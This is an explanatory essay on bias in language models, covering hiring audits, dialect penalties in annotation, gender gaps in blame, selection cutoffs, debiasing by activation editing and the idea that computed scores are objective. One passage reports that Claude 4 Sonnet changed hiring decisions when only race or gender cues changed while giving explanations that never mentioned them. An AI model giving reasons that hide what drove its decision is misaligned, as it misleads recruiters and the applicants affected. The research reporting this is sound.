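| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
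|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With reasoning, Claude's share of words following the stereotype fell from about 80% to 59%, where 50% would be neutral. The drop for GPT could have other causes, because the version with reasoning was a different model. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so the researchers could only ask it to think step by step. They picked the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent biases in the original study, so the averages are probably higher than they would be for a wider selection.

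Apsel and Jones then tried words with no connection to social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but it often appears near bad things, such as damage and illness. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so the models that improved on social stereotypes still relied on other associations. They may have learned in post-training to avoid stereotypes they detect, and reasoning may give them more opportunity to do so. If so, the improvement might not extend to stereotypes that are hard to detect, such as those in the choice of pronoun for an animal.

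Many assistants now reason by default, so tests without reasoning could make some of them look more biased than they are in use. However, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found that reasoning did not significantly reduce their implicit bias, which was strongest for race. When they gave the models medical decisions to make, stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices. This is better evidence than a word-list test that the associations can matter in use, although it doesn't establish that they caused the choices, and the decisions were test cases that didn't involve real patients.

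## Do the stereotypes change how models judge people?

A model that links Black people with unpleasant words could still rate a Black applicant's résumé fairly. In direct tests, most models judge people slightly differently by gender and race, but often in the opposite direction to the familiar prejudices. Many recent chatbots slightly favour women and Black applicants in hiring, and they tend to blame men more than women for the same behaviour. Models give the largest penalties to texts in African American English, even when the texts don't mention race.

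### The matched-pair test

Most of this evidence comes from matched-pair tests, which economists developed to study employers. A researcher prepares two applications that differ only in a cue to the applicant's group, usually a name, and counts how often each gets a reply. The 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan is the best known. In a larger one from 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big US companies. Employers replied to applications with white-sounding names 1.6 percentage points more often, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which repeated the test with language models.

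Only the pairs that get different decisions reveal a bias. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applicants and asked whether to invite each person to a phone interview. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with a white-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with a Black-sounding name. It treated both applicants alike in the other 94%. The gap is therefore:

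$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.1\%$$

Everything else in the pair is identical, so a difference this consistent must come from the name. Names also hint at age and social class, though, so the test doesn't show which association caused the difference.

A matched-pair test can also miss a bias. Amazon's tool gave higher scores for words such as "executed", which were more common on men's résumés. If a researcher changed only the name on a résumé, "executed" would appear in both versions and the test would not detect the bias, even though women as a group would still score lower.

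Comparing groups only with each other can hide effects common to all of them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tested résumés with no name. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified applicant lower with any name, male or female, than with none. A version of Claude rated a well-qualified applicant higher with a name of either gender than with none.

### Names and dialect in short texts

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to annotate texts, which means labelling them in large numbers by qualities such as tone or toxicity. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, from nine organisations and collected more than 4 million judgments.

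Törnberg's first experiment used 211 short introductions, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each began with a first name typical of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the people, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. He then compared how often the models answered "yes" for each minority group with how often they did for the same texts under white names.

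Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was only 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in just one model. Eighteen also rated them as more gossipy, by an average of 1.9 points. The clearest gap was in self-discipline, where people with Black names scored 6 points lower on average and the difference was significant in seven models.

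Most models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident, less sociable and less likely to be leaders. They also rated people with Hispanic names as more intelligent, but more likely to be poor. Some results contradicted stereotypes. For example, 18 models rated people with Arab names as less angry.

If the direction of each gap were a coin toss, at least 18 of 19 models would lean towards "more aggressive" only about once in 26,000 tries. This figure overstates the evidence, because the models were probably trained on similar text and were all given the same names. Törnberg picked names that an embedding placed closest to phrases such as "Black American man". His list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which sound old-fashioned as well as Black, so any effect of perceived age could shift all 19 models' judgments in the same direction. The experiment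 is good evidence that names shift judgments slightly in many models, but the cause of any single gap is uncertain.

The second experiment used dialect instead of names. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in Standard American English, then rewrote each in African American English, keeping the content the same and applying nine documented features of the dialect, such as dropping "is" or using "ain't". The table shows the effects of a Black name and of the dialect on the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points averaged over the 19 models.

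| Question about the text or its author | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

All 19 models also rated the messages in African American English as angrier, by an average of 15 points, and 18 rated them as more toxic, by 9 points.

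The question about professional tone may exaggerate the bias. A model could answer "no" because it has learned that American offices expect Standard English, although Törnberg argues that nothing in the dialect itself justifies the penalty. Office norms can't explain the answers to other questions. Llama 4 Maverick never answered that the writer was likely to have been in prison when an introduction was in Standard English, but it did so 22% of the time when the same introductions were in African American English. For drug use, the figure rose from 0.4% to 27%.

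Hofmann and his co-authors found similar penalties in models up to GPT-4, and this experiment extends the finding to models in use in early 2026. But the experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, and Törnberg built the dialect versions from a list of features instead of collecting them from speakers. Real writing may contain fewer of these features per sentence, which would probably make the penalties smaller.

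The same models that marked down the dialect rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that post-training has corrected, or overcorrected, the bias auditors look for most often, which is lower scores for job applicants with Black names. Auditors rarely check for dialect bias. His explanation fits the pattern, but he didn't compare the models before and after post-training.

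### Searching a pile of résumés

Some hiring software works like a search engine. It turns the job description and every résumé into vectors, and ranks the résumés by how close they are to the job description, using the cosine. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that can do this. (Caliskan also co-wrote the Word Embedding Association Test.)

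*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) tested three models by putting 80 different names on each of 554 résumés and comparing the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each job, the study selected the 10% of résumés closest to the description, then checked whether one group's names appeared among them significantly more often than another's. Testing each model on each occupation gave 27 tests for gender and 27 for race.

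Men's names did better in 51.9% of the gender tests, women's names in 11.1%, and neither in 37%. White names did better in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Black men's names did worst. They did worse than white men's names in every test and better than Black women's names in only 14.8% of tests.

These percentages measure how often models favored a group, not how strongly. Models favored white names in 85.1% of tests, and a narrow but statistically significant lead counts as much toward that figure as an overwhelming one.

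The results may also partly reflect how rare the names were. To imitate the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. Rarity can't explain everything, because Black women's names were about as rare as Black men's and did much better. The education blogger Stephen Downes also points out that all three models come from one model, Mistral-7B, and calls the study fairly narrow.

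### Asking a chatbot to screen applicants

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how chatbots score résumés, and a version with more models later appeared in *PNAS Nexus*. According to the researchers' summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), five chatbots each scored about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100, with experience, education and skills assigned at random. All five gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

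According to the summary, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. A test that compared all Black applicants with all white applicants would have found little difference, because the advantage for Black women would have offset most of the penalty for Black men.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the newer models significantly favoured white applicants or men. Nine favoured Black applicants by between 0.4 and 3 points, and ten of the 12 tested for gender favoured women by between 0.2 and 5.8 points.

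The apparent reversal between generations of models depends on a single older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model was also unusual in accepting 91% of all applicants, while the others accepted between 13% and 81%. The newer models don't show a steady trend. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender, while GLM-5.1, released a month later, favoured Black applicants by 1.6 points.

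In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 scenarios. The chosen person received something desirable in half of the scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a place at university, and something unpleasant in the rest, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each person had a different document, such as an application letter, so Rozado repeated every choice with the gender labels swapped to ensure that neither gender had better documents overall.

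In the desirable scenarios, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, though the two scenarios about medical treatment showed no significant difference. In the unpleasant scenarios, the models chose the man only slightly more often, 51.3% of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny or absent.

The order of the two people mattered about as much as their gender, since the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time in the desirable scenarios. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, found much stronger effects in older models. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. It chose women 54.8% of the time overall, so its preference for women rarely changed the outcome. An order effect could become a gender or racial bias if the software lists applicants in an order related to their group.

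### Why the hiring results conflict

The studies disagree even on who benefits.

| Study | Models | Task | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 search models | Rank résumés by closeness to a job description | Men usually ahead | White names usually ahead |
| An and colleagues | 5 chatbots | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | Women ahead | Black men behind white men in most models |
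| Gao and colleagues | 14 chatbots | Accept or reject one applicant | Men ahead in the 2023 model, women ahead or no gap in the others | White names ahead in the 2023 model, Black names ahead or no gap in the others |
| Rozado | 20 chatbots | Choose between two people | Women ahead when the outcome is desirable | Almost no difference |

Part of the explanation may be how developers train each kind of model. A search model learns to place related texts close together, so it may keep more of the associations from its original training text. Chatbots go through post-training, in which developers try to discourage discrimination. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that chatbots slightly favoured women and non-white applicants, and they suspect post-training is the cause. That would fit the shift towards female characters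 in OLMo's stories after post-training. But none of these hiring studies compared a model before and after post-training. *Monocultural Biases* made that comparison with OLMo 3 and found that training on example answers removed a small effect in favour of Black applicants, the opposite of what the post-training explanation predicts.

Training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but studies of the same version can also disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of one version of ChatGPT. One found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find bias over pregnancy and political affiliation.

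The task also affects the size of a gap. When a model compares two people directly, it has to choose one, so a weak preference for women can decide every close case. When it rates people one at a time, it can give both the same score. Rozado cites an earlier study in which chatbots preferred women in direct comparisons but treated men and women almost equally when they rated résumés individually.

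Small changes to a prompt can lead a model to favor applicants of one race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave chatbots real résumés and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the chatbots accepted Black and white applicants at about the same rate. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants.

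An employer therefore can't infer much about its own software from a published result, even one for the same model. It would have to test the model with its own prompt, job descriptions and type of applicant.

### Blame in personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots to judge their behaviour. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMA-Bench, a test made up of 1,298 messages in which someone asking for advice describes their own bad behaviour. In one, the user keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Each message has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Ten recent models replied to both, and one of the ten, Gemini 3 Pro, also rated all the replies.

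In conflicts between partners, replies put the whole blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women. GPT-5.4 put the whole blame on 90% of men and 68% of women. Men also got more condemnation and less empathy. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the gap in full blame was about 6 points.

The results only partly support the argument that harsher replies to men are justified because men's violence tends to be more dangerous. The gap in how serious the replies made the behaviour sound was widest for minor violence, but the gap in full blame was narrowest there, at 19 points, and widest for invasions of privacy, at 26.

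Gemini 3 Pro's ratings may be slightly biased, because its own replies blamed men more and a reply that mentions "your girlfriend" reveals the user's gender. But three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the users' gender agreed with the ratings about 80% of the time, so rater bias probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

A more serious problem is that the partner's gender changes too. In the beekeeping example, the man has wronged a girlfriend and the woman a boyfriend, so the model could be harsh on men, protective of women, or both. The gap is much smaller in the public conflicts, which avoid this problem by leaving the other person's gender unspecified.

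Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and made four versions of each, one for each combination of the two people's genders. In one dispute, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree is worth the rent and debt. All four models in the study sided with him when his partner was a man, but three of them blamed him when his partner was a woman.

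Across all the disputes, making the person under judgment a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 9.2. Much of the apparent harshness towards men in GAMA-Bench may therefore be protectiveness towards the women they had wronged.

The figure of 9.2 makes the effect sound larger than it is. The models gave most disputes the same verdict in every version, and changing one person's gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts. Some of those changes were random, since GPT-5 mini sometimes gave different verdicts on identical text. Changes in women's favour outnumbered changes against them by 1.7 to 5.2 per 100 comparisons. In another recent study, the average gap in blame was just 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 7 (reported in Popular AI, 2026, *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship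 advice?*).

Models that favour women here can still reproduce stereotypes about them. Psychologists have long observed that people rate women as kinder and more in need of protection than men, but often as less competent. A model that reproduces this pattern could favour a woman when judging a quarrel and still describe her as an assistant rather than an engineer.

### How a small gap grows at a cutoff

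Many of these gaps are a few points or less, but a small difference in average scores can become a large difference in who gets an interview. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower, and the employer sets a cutoff that 5% of group A pass. That cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above group A's average. It is 1.845 standard deviations above group B's average, so only 3.25% of group B pass. Group B's pass rate is then 65% of group A's.

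US federal guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb for such cases, called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, officials generally treat this as evidence that the selection method has an unequal impact. The rule doesn't define discrimination, since a smaller difference can still matter legally and a larger one may mean little if there are few applicants.

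The same gap of 0.2 standard deviations can pass or fail the rule, depending on how selective the employer is.

| Group A passing | Group B passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 35% | 27.9% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 3.25% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |

The gaps in the chatbot studies are mostly smaller than this. An and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores would lower Black men's chances of passing by 1.4 percentage points with a cutoff of 80 points, which about 35% of applicants would pass. That makes the ratio about 0.96 and implies a gap of roughly 0.04 standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. With the same gap, the ratio would be about 0.92 even if only 5% passed.

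Some models come closer to the limit. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku accepted about a quarter of applicants and favoured women by 5.8 percentage points, so it accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. At a ratio of 0.79, it would narrowly fail the rule, with men as the disadvantaged group. The employers in the 2004 experiment responded 50% more often to white-sounding names, a ratio of 0.67. By that measure, the chatbots in Gao's study were much less biased than those employers, though employers today may behave differently.

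Gaps between groups can affect many people even when the ratio is above 0.8. VoxDev's article estimates that the gaps could change the prospects of about 150,000 Black men and a million women in the US, even if employers used the models only for entry-level jobs. The estimate assumes that employers everywhere adopt the same kind of model and cutoff, so it is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

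### Hiding names

The simplest remedy is to hide the applicant's group from the model. When Rozado removed the line stating each person's ethnicity, the small differences between ethnic groups disappeared. Removing the gender line lowered women's share only from 56.4% to 54.1%, probably because first names still indicated gender.

Even without names, résumés can contain clues to race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to résumés without names. Some listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, where most students are white. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers altered the models' internal signals for race, which suggests that race was the main reason for it.

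*Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* notes that women and men tend to write differently, so employers may infer gender even from an anonymous résumé. Models can make similar guesses when asked. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) removed signs of gender from 958 French patient records and had nine models guess whether each patient was a man or a woman. Most tended to guess "man" for manual workers and "woman" for homemakers. This shows that models can still associate other details with gender after names are removed, though it doesn't show that they would guess a person's gender unprompted while screening a résumé.

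A company could also remove details such as colleges, clubs and awards, but these are often relevant to whether a person can do the job. Hiding names doesn't hide dialect, which had by far the largest effect in Törnberg's experiments.

Order effects are easier to deal with. Rozado recommends running each comparison several times with the people in random order and averaging the results. This takes more computation but evens out the advantage of coming first. It does not remove any preference for one gender.

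### Telling the model not to discriminate

Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a short reminder of anti-discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In simple tests, all the models then treated Black and white applicants almost equally, as earlier studies had found. The instructions stopped working when the prompt became more realistic. When details about Meta were added, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black applicants grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. Women also gained an advantage over men, usually a smaller one.

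The researchers suspected that the models were reacting to phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture. They deleted those phrases, and the gap stayed about the same.

When the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before deciding, the racial gap in the prompt about Meta disappeared. The gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who had tested the prompt without that instruction would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

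The explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signs of race or gender changed, but it gave ordinary reasons for both decisions and never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter who read those reasons would have no grounds to object, and in a University of Washington experiment with 528 participants, people tended to follow biased recommendations anyway.

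### Editing the model's internal states

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change inside the model. Their method resembles hard debiasing, but it works on the vectors a chatbot computes while reading rather than on a fixed list of word vectors. They ran the model on invented texts about Black people and white people, averaged the vectors for each group, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

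While the model reads a résumé, the method sets the amount of race in each internal state to the midpoint between the two averages. If $v$ is the state, $u$ is the direction with length 1 and $b$ is the midpoint, the new state is:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose texts about white people average 3 along the direction and texts about Black people average 1. The edit sets every state to the midpoint, 2, whether it measured 2.8 or 1.1 before, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Hard debiasing sets this number to zero instead, but the Gemma 3 models stopped giving usable answers under that method.

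The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than 1, including with the realistic prompts. It also worked on the résumés that revealed race only through a college, although the researchers had found the directions using texts that stated or signalled race more openly. Gonen and Goldberg showed that information about gender can remain after a gender direction is removed, so some information about race probably remained too, but any that did had little effect on the decisions in these tests.

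The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than half a point in two of the four edited models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the other two, both Gemma 3 models. The edit also requires access to a model's internal states. A company that rents GPT-4o or Claude over the internet doesn't have this access, so it would depend on the developer to make the change.

The researchers tested only Black and white men and women as applicants, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. They would need to find a separate direction for age, disability or any other trait, which requires someone to think of the trait first. They also didn't test dialect. The edit might reduce dialect bias if models treat African American English as a sign of race, but it would probably help less if they rate it lower simply because it isn't Standard English.

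## Why is a computed result not objective just because it was computed?

A computer produced every result in the hiring studies, yet small changes to a prompt could change which applicants a chatbot favoured. Organisations that use computed scores still defend them as objective. The Austrian public employment service built a statistical model to help allocate job training. It told critics that it aimed for the "highest objectivity possible" and that the model's predictions followed people's real chances on the labour market. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) quotes this reply as an example of a common mistake.

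The argument behind such replies usually runs like this:

1. A machine has no motives, so it can't be prejudiced.
2. It applies the same procedure to everyone.
3. Its result is therefore neutral and correct.

The two premises are largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Drawing it anyway is the objectivity fallacy.

### No motives, one procedure

A résumé-scoring program can reproduce human bias even though it has no stake in who gets the job, because it learned from records produced by people with motives. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) describe a recruiter who is less likely to see ambition or self-confidence in a woman. If that recruiter's decisions become the training data, a program that predicts them accurately will also mark women down.

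A rule can also be unfair when nobody has a bad motive. In 1955 the Duke Power Company, a US employer, began requiring a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement was the same for everyone, but it ruled out many of the company's Black employees. The Supreme Court found in 1971 that the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*). Under the legal doctrine that came out of the case, an employee doesn't have to prove that the company meant to exclude anyone.

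A procedure can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy for everybody. Applying one procedure to everyone still has advantages. A conventional scoring program gives a résumé the same score on Monday and on Friday, which a tired recruiter may not. Chatbots are less reliable, since their answers can depend on the order of the applicants or vary at random.

The same procedure can also suit some people better than others. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, gives the example of Ambien, a sleeping drug that US regulators approved in 1992 with one recommended dose for both sexes. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between them. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should have, and many still had enough of it in their bodies the next morning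 to impair their driving.

### Four meanings of "objective"

This mistake is easy to make because "objective" has several meanings, and a computed score can be objective in one sense but not in others.

| Meaning | What it requires of a résumé score | Does computing the score guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free of personal motive | No one's feelings about the applicant affect the calculation | Mostly, but the training records may contain other people's prejudices |
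| Consistent | The same résumé always gets the same score | Yes for a fixed formula, often not for a chatbot |
| Accurate | Applicants with high scores do the job better | No |
| Free of value judgments | No one had to decide what matters or which mistakes are worse | No |

Amazon's recruiting tool had no personal motives, and it may well have been consistent. But Dastin's sources said its recommendations were almost random, so it wasn't accurate. It also depended on a decision by Amazon's engineers to look for résumés like those of past applicants.

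Accuracy is harder to establish for predictions about people than for measurements such as height. If a model gives a borrower a 30% chance of default and she defaults, nobody can tell from her case alone whether 30% was wrong. Developers can only check accuracy across many people, and models that do equally well on average can give the same person different probabilities. Höltgen and Williamson cite work on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which equally good models commonly gave predictions for the same person that differed by 20 to 40 percentage points.

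They also ran their own test with models that predicted Americans' incomes in 2018. One model learned from 2017 data and the other from 2014 to 2017 data. The two were about equally accurate, yet around 10% of their predictions differed by at least 10%. If a bank used such models, whether some customers got a loan would depend on how many years of data an engineer had chosen, and accuracy would be no reason to prefer either choice.

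Höltgen and Williamson go further and conclude that a person has no single true probability of defaulting or committing a crime. Someone's risk of lung cancer, for example, depends on whether you compare her with people of her age, with smokers of her age, or with smokers of her age who eat as she does. With enough details, the comparison group contains only her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Even if a true number exists and the models only approximate it, as a statistician could argue, that makes little difference to a rejected applicant, because nobody can check which model came closest.

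### Why machines and rules seemed objective

The idea that a result is objective when no human has interfered with it is fairly recent. In *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), Daston and Galison trace it to the mid-19th century through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference works of fields such as anatomy and botany. Earlier atlas makers were proud of their judgment about which specimen was typical, but their successors saw such judgment as a temptation to distort the facts. They turned to photographs and self-recording instruments under the slogan "Let nature speak for itself". Daston and Galison call the ideal of removing human judgment mechanical objectivity, and say that machines offered scientists "freedom from will".

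A camera could keep an artist's theories out of a picture, but someone still had to decide which liver to photograph and from which side. Daston and Galison also argue that the modern word "objectivity" mixes separate ideas, including reliability, correct procedure and emotional detachment. This helps explain how people can see that a machine has no emotions and conclude that its results are correct.

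The historian Theodore Porter gives a more political explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and restates it in the article *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996). He argues that officials and experts adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders don't trust their judgment. From 1936, for example, US law required the Army Corps of Engineers to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Railways and electricity companies, which saw the Corps as a competitor, attacked its figures, and the Corps had to spell out its methods in increasing detail.

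The rules didn't settle the matter on the Kings River in California, where both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build a large dam. A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or through flood control. Each agency calculated benefits by its own method, and the two methods gave contradictory results. The answer depended on which method was used, and the calculations couldn't determine which method to use. The political fight lasted more than a decade.

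Porter notes that a rigid tax code has real advantages even when its results are imperfect, because people would soon suspect tax officials of abusing their power if those officials could decide what each person ought to pay. A fixed scoring formula likewise has some value even if it is a poor guide to who can do the job, because it protects applicants from a recruiter's whims.

### Choices made before the calculation

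Somebody has to choose the training text and, for a chatbot, write the prompt. The experiments by Brunet and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks showed that either choice can change the size of a bias.

The developer also has to choose the target, which is what the model learns to predict. Employers want to know who is qualified, but no database records that directly, so they use a substitute, such as whom the company hired in the past. Weerts and colleagues give two other examples. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data records who was arrested again, which includes some innocent people and leaves out people whose crimes the police never noticed. Health services want to know who needs care, but the data records what people's care cost. If a group has trouble getting treatment, its costs will be low however ill its members are, and a program trained on costs will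 direct too little help to them.

More data of the same kind won't solve this problem. In *Our touching faith in numbers*, Porter points out that a government can lower its recorded Covid cases by testing less, without making anyone healthier. Arrest figures similarly depend on where the police look. A model can predict a distorted target accurately, and its high accuracy score will make the distortion harder to notice.

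Developers also choose which facts about a person the model may use. Höltgen and Williamson report experiments on three large datasets in which leaving out a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, reduced a measure of the gap between groups by 15% to 80%. Accuracy hardly fell and sometimes rose. So a developer may have to choose between models that are about equally accurate but treat groups very differently, and cannot make that choice on accuracy alone.

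### One model, three cut-offs

Many models give each applicant a probability, and someone must choose the cutoff. Programmers often use 50%, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes this as a convention without a clear principle behind it.

A better method starts from the cost of mistakes. Suppose an employer says that interviewing an unsuitable applicant costs 1 unit, and rejecting a suitable one costs $\beta$ units. If an applicant has a probability $p$ of being suitable, the expected cost of an interview is $1-p$ and the expected cost of rejection is $\beta p$. The interview is the cheaper option, or at least no dearer, when

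$$1 - p \le \beta p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula for allocating donated kidneys. It sets $\beta$ at 0.5 for its main results, which gives a cut-off of two-thirds.

In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, the model gives 30 people a 60% probability of being suitable. Its probabilities are right on average, so 18 of those 30 are suitable.

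| Score | Applicants | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Three employers use this model and disagree only about $\beta$.

| Employer's view of rejecting a suitable person | Cut-off | Interviewed | Unsuitable people interviewed | Suitable people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as a wasted interview ($\beta$ = 0.5) | 67% | 20 | 4 | 34 |
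| Equally bad ($\beta$ = 1) | 50% | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| Twice as bad ($\beta$ = 2) | 33% | 80 | 34 | 4 |

An applicant who scores 60% gets an interview from the second employer but not from the first, even though her résumé, the model and her score are the same. The first employer can't truthfully tell her that the computer rejected her, because the outcomes differed because of that employer's view that a wasted interview is worse than a missed candidate. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes the general point that a cut-off reflects how the decision-maker values the two kinds of mistake.

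Fairness between groups also requires a choice, as the same example can show. Suppose those 100 applicants were all men, and 100 women also applied. Ten of the women score 80%, 20 score 60%, 30 score 40% and 40 score 20%. As before, the share of applicants who are suitable at each score equals that score, so 40 of the women are suitable, compared with 50 of the men. With a cut-off of 50%, the employer rejects 16 of the 50 suitable men (32%) but 20 of the 40 suitable women (50%). It also interviews 32% of the unsuitable men and only 17% of the unsuitable women.

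A score can mean the same thing for both sexes while suitable women are rejected more often than suitable men. Weerts and colleagues describe this pattern for résumé software. An employer using it could lower the cut-off for women to a third and would reject only 20% of the suitable women. But a woman who scored 40% would then pass, while a man with the same score would be rejected.

A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 of its scores and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders answered that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups. Mathematicians then proved that no method can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates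 and its predictions are imperfect. Johnson notes that critics and defenders ended up arguing about which mistakes do more harm, a question that can't be settled mathematically.

### Can any algorithm be free of value judgments?

Johnson thinks that even a perfect engineer, with no prejudices or commercial pressures, could not build a value-free algorithm for decisions about people. Any finite set of data fits many different conclusions, so a program needs further assumptions to get from past cases to new ones. Defenders of value-free science accept this but want scientists to rely only on standards that help them find the truth, such as accuracy and simplicity. Johnson replies that choosing between these standards depends on what the result is for. In the Ambien trials, it was simpler to assume that everyone metabolized the drug the same way, but that assumption harmed women.

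Her other main argument is about inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist must be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Heather Douglas later developed the argument and added that scientists have a particular duty of care because the public treats them as authorities. Johnson applies it to software that recognises human shapes. The engineer cannot work out from the images how accurate the software must be, because that depends on its use. An accuracy of 75% is acceptable if the software switches on office lights, but not if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians.

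The same problem affects research on algorithms. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, governments may give up on useful programmes, but if they wrongly conclude that the outcomes are predictable, governments may waste money and harm the people they meant to help. Researchers have to weigh these risks against each other before they decide what the results show.

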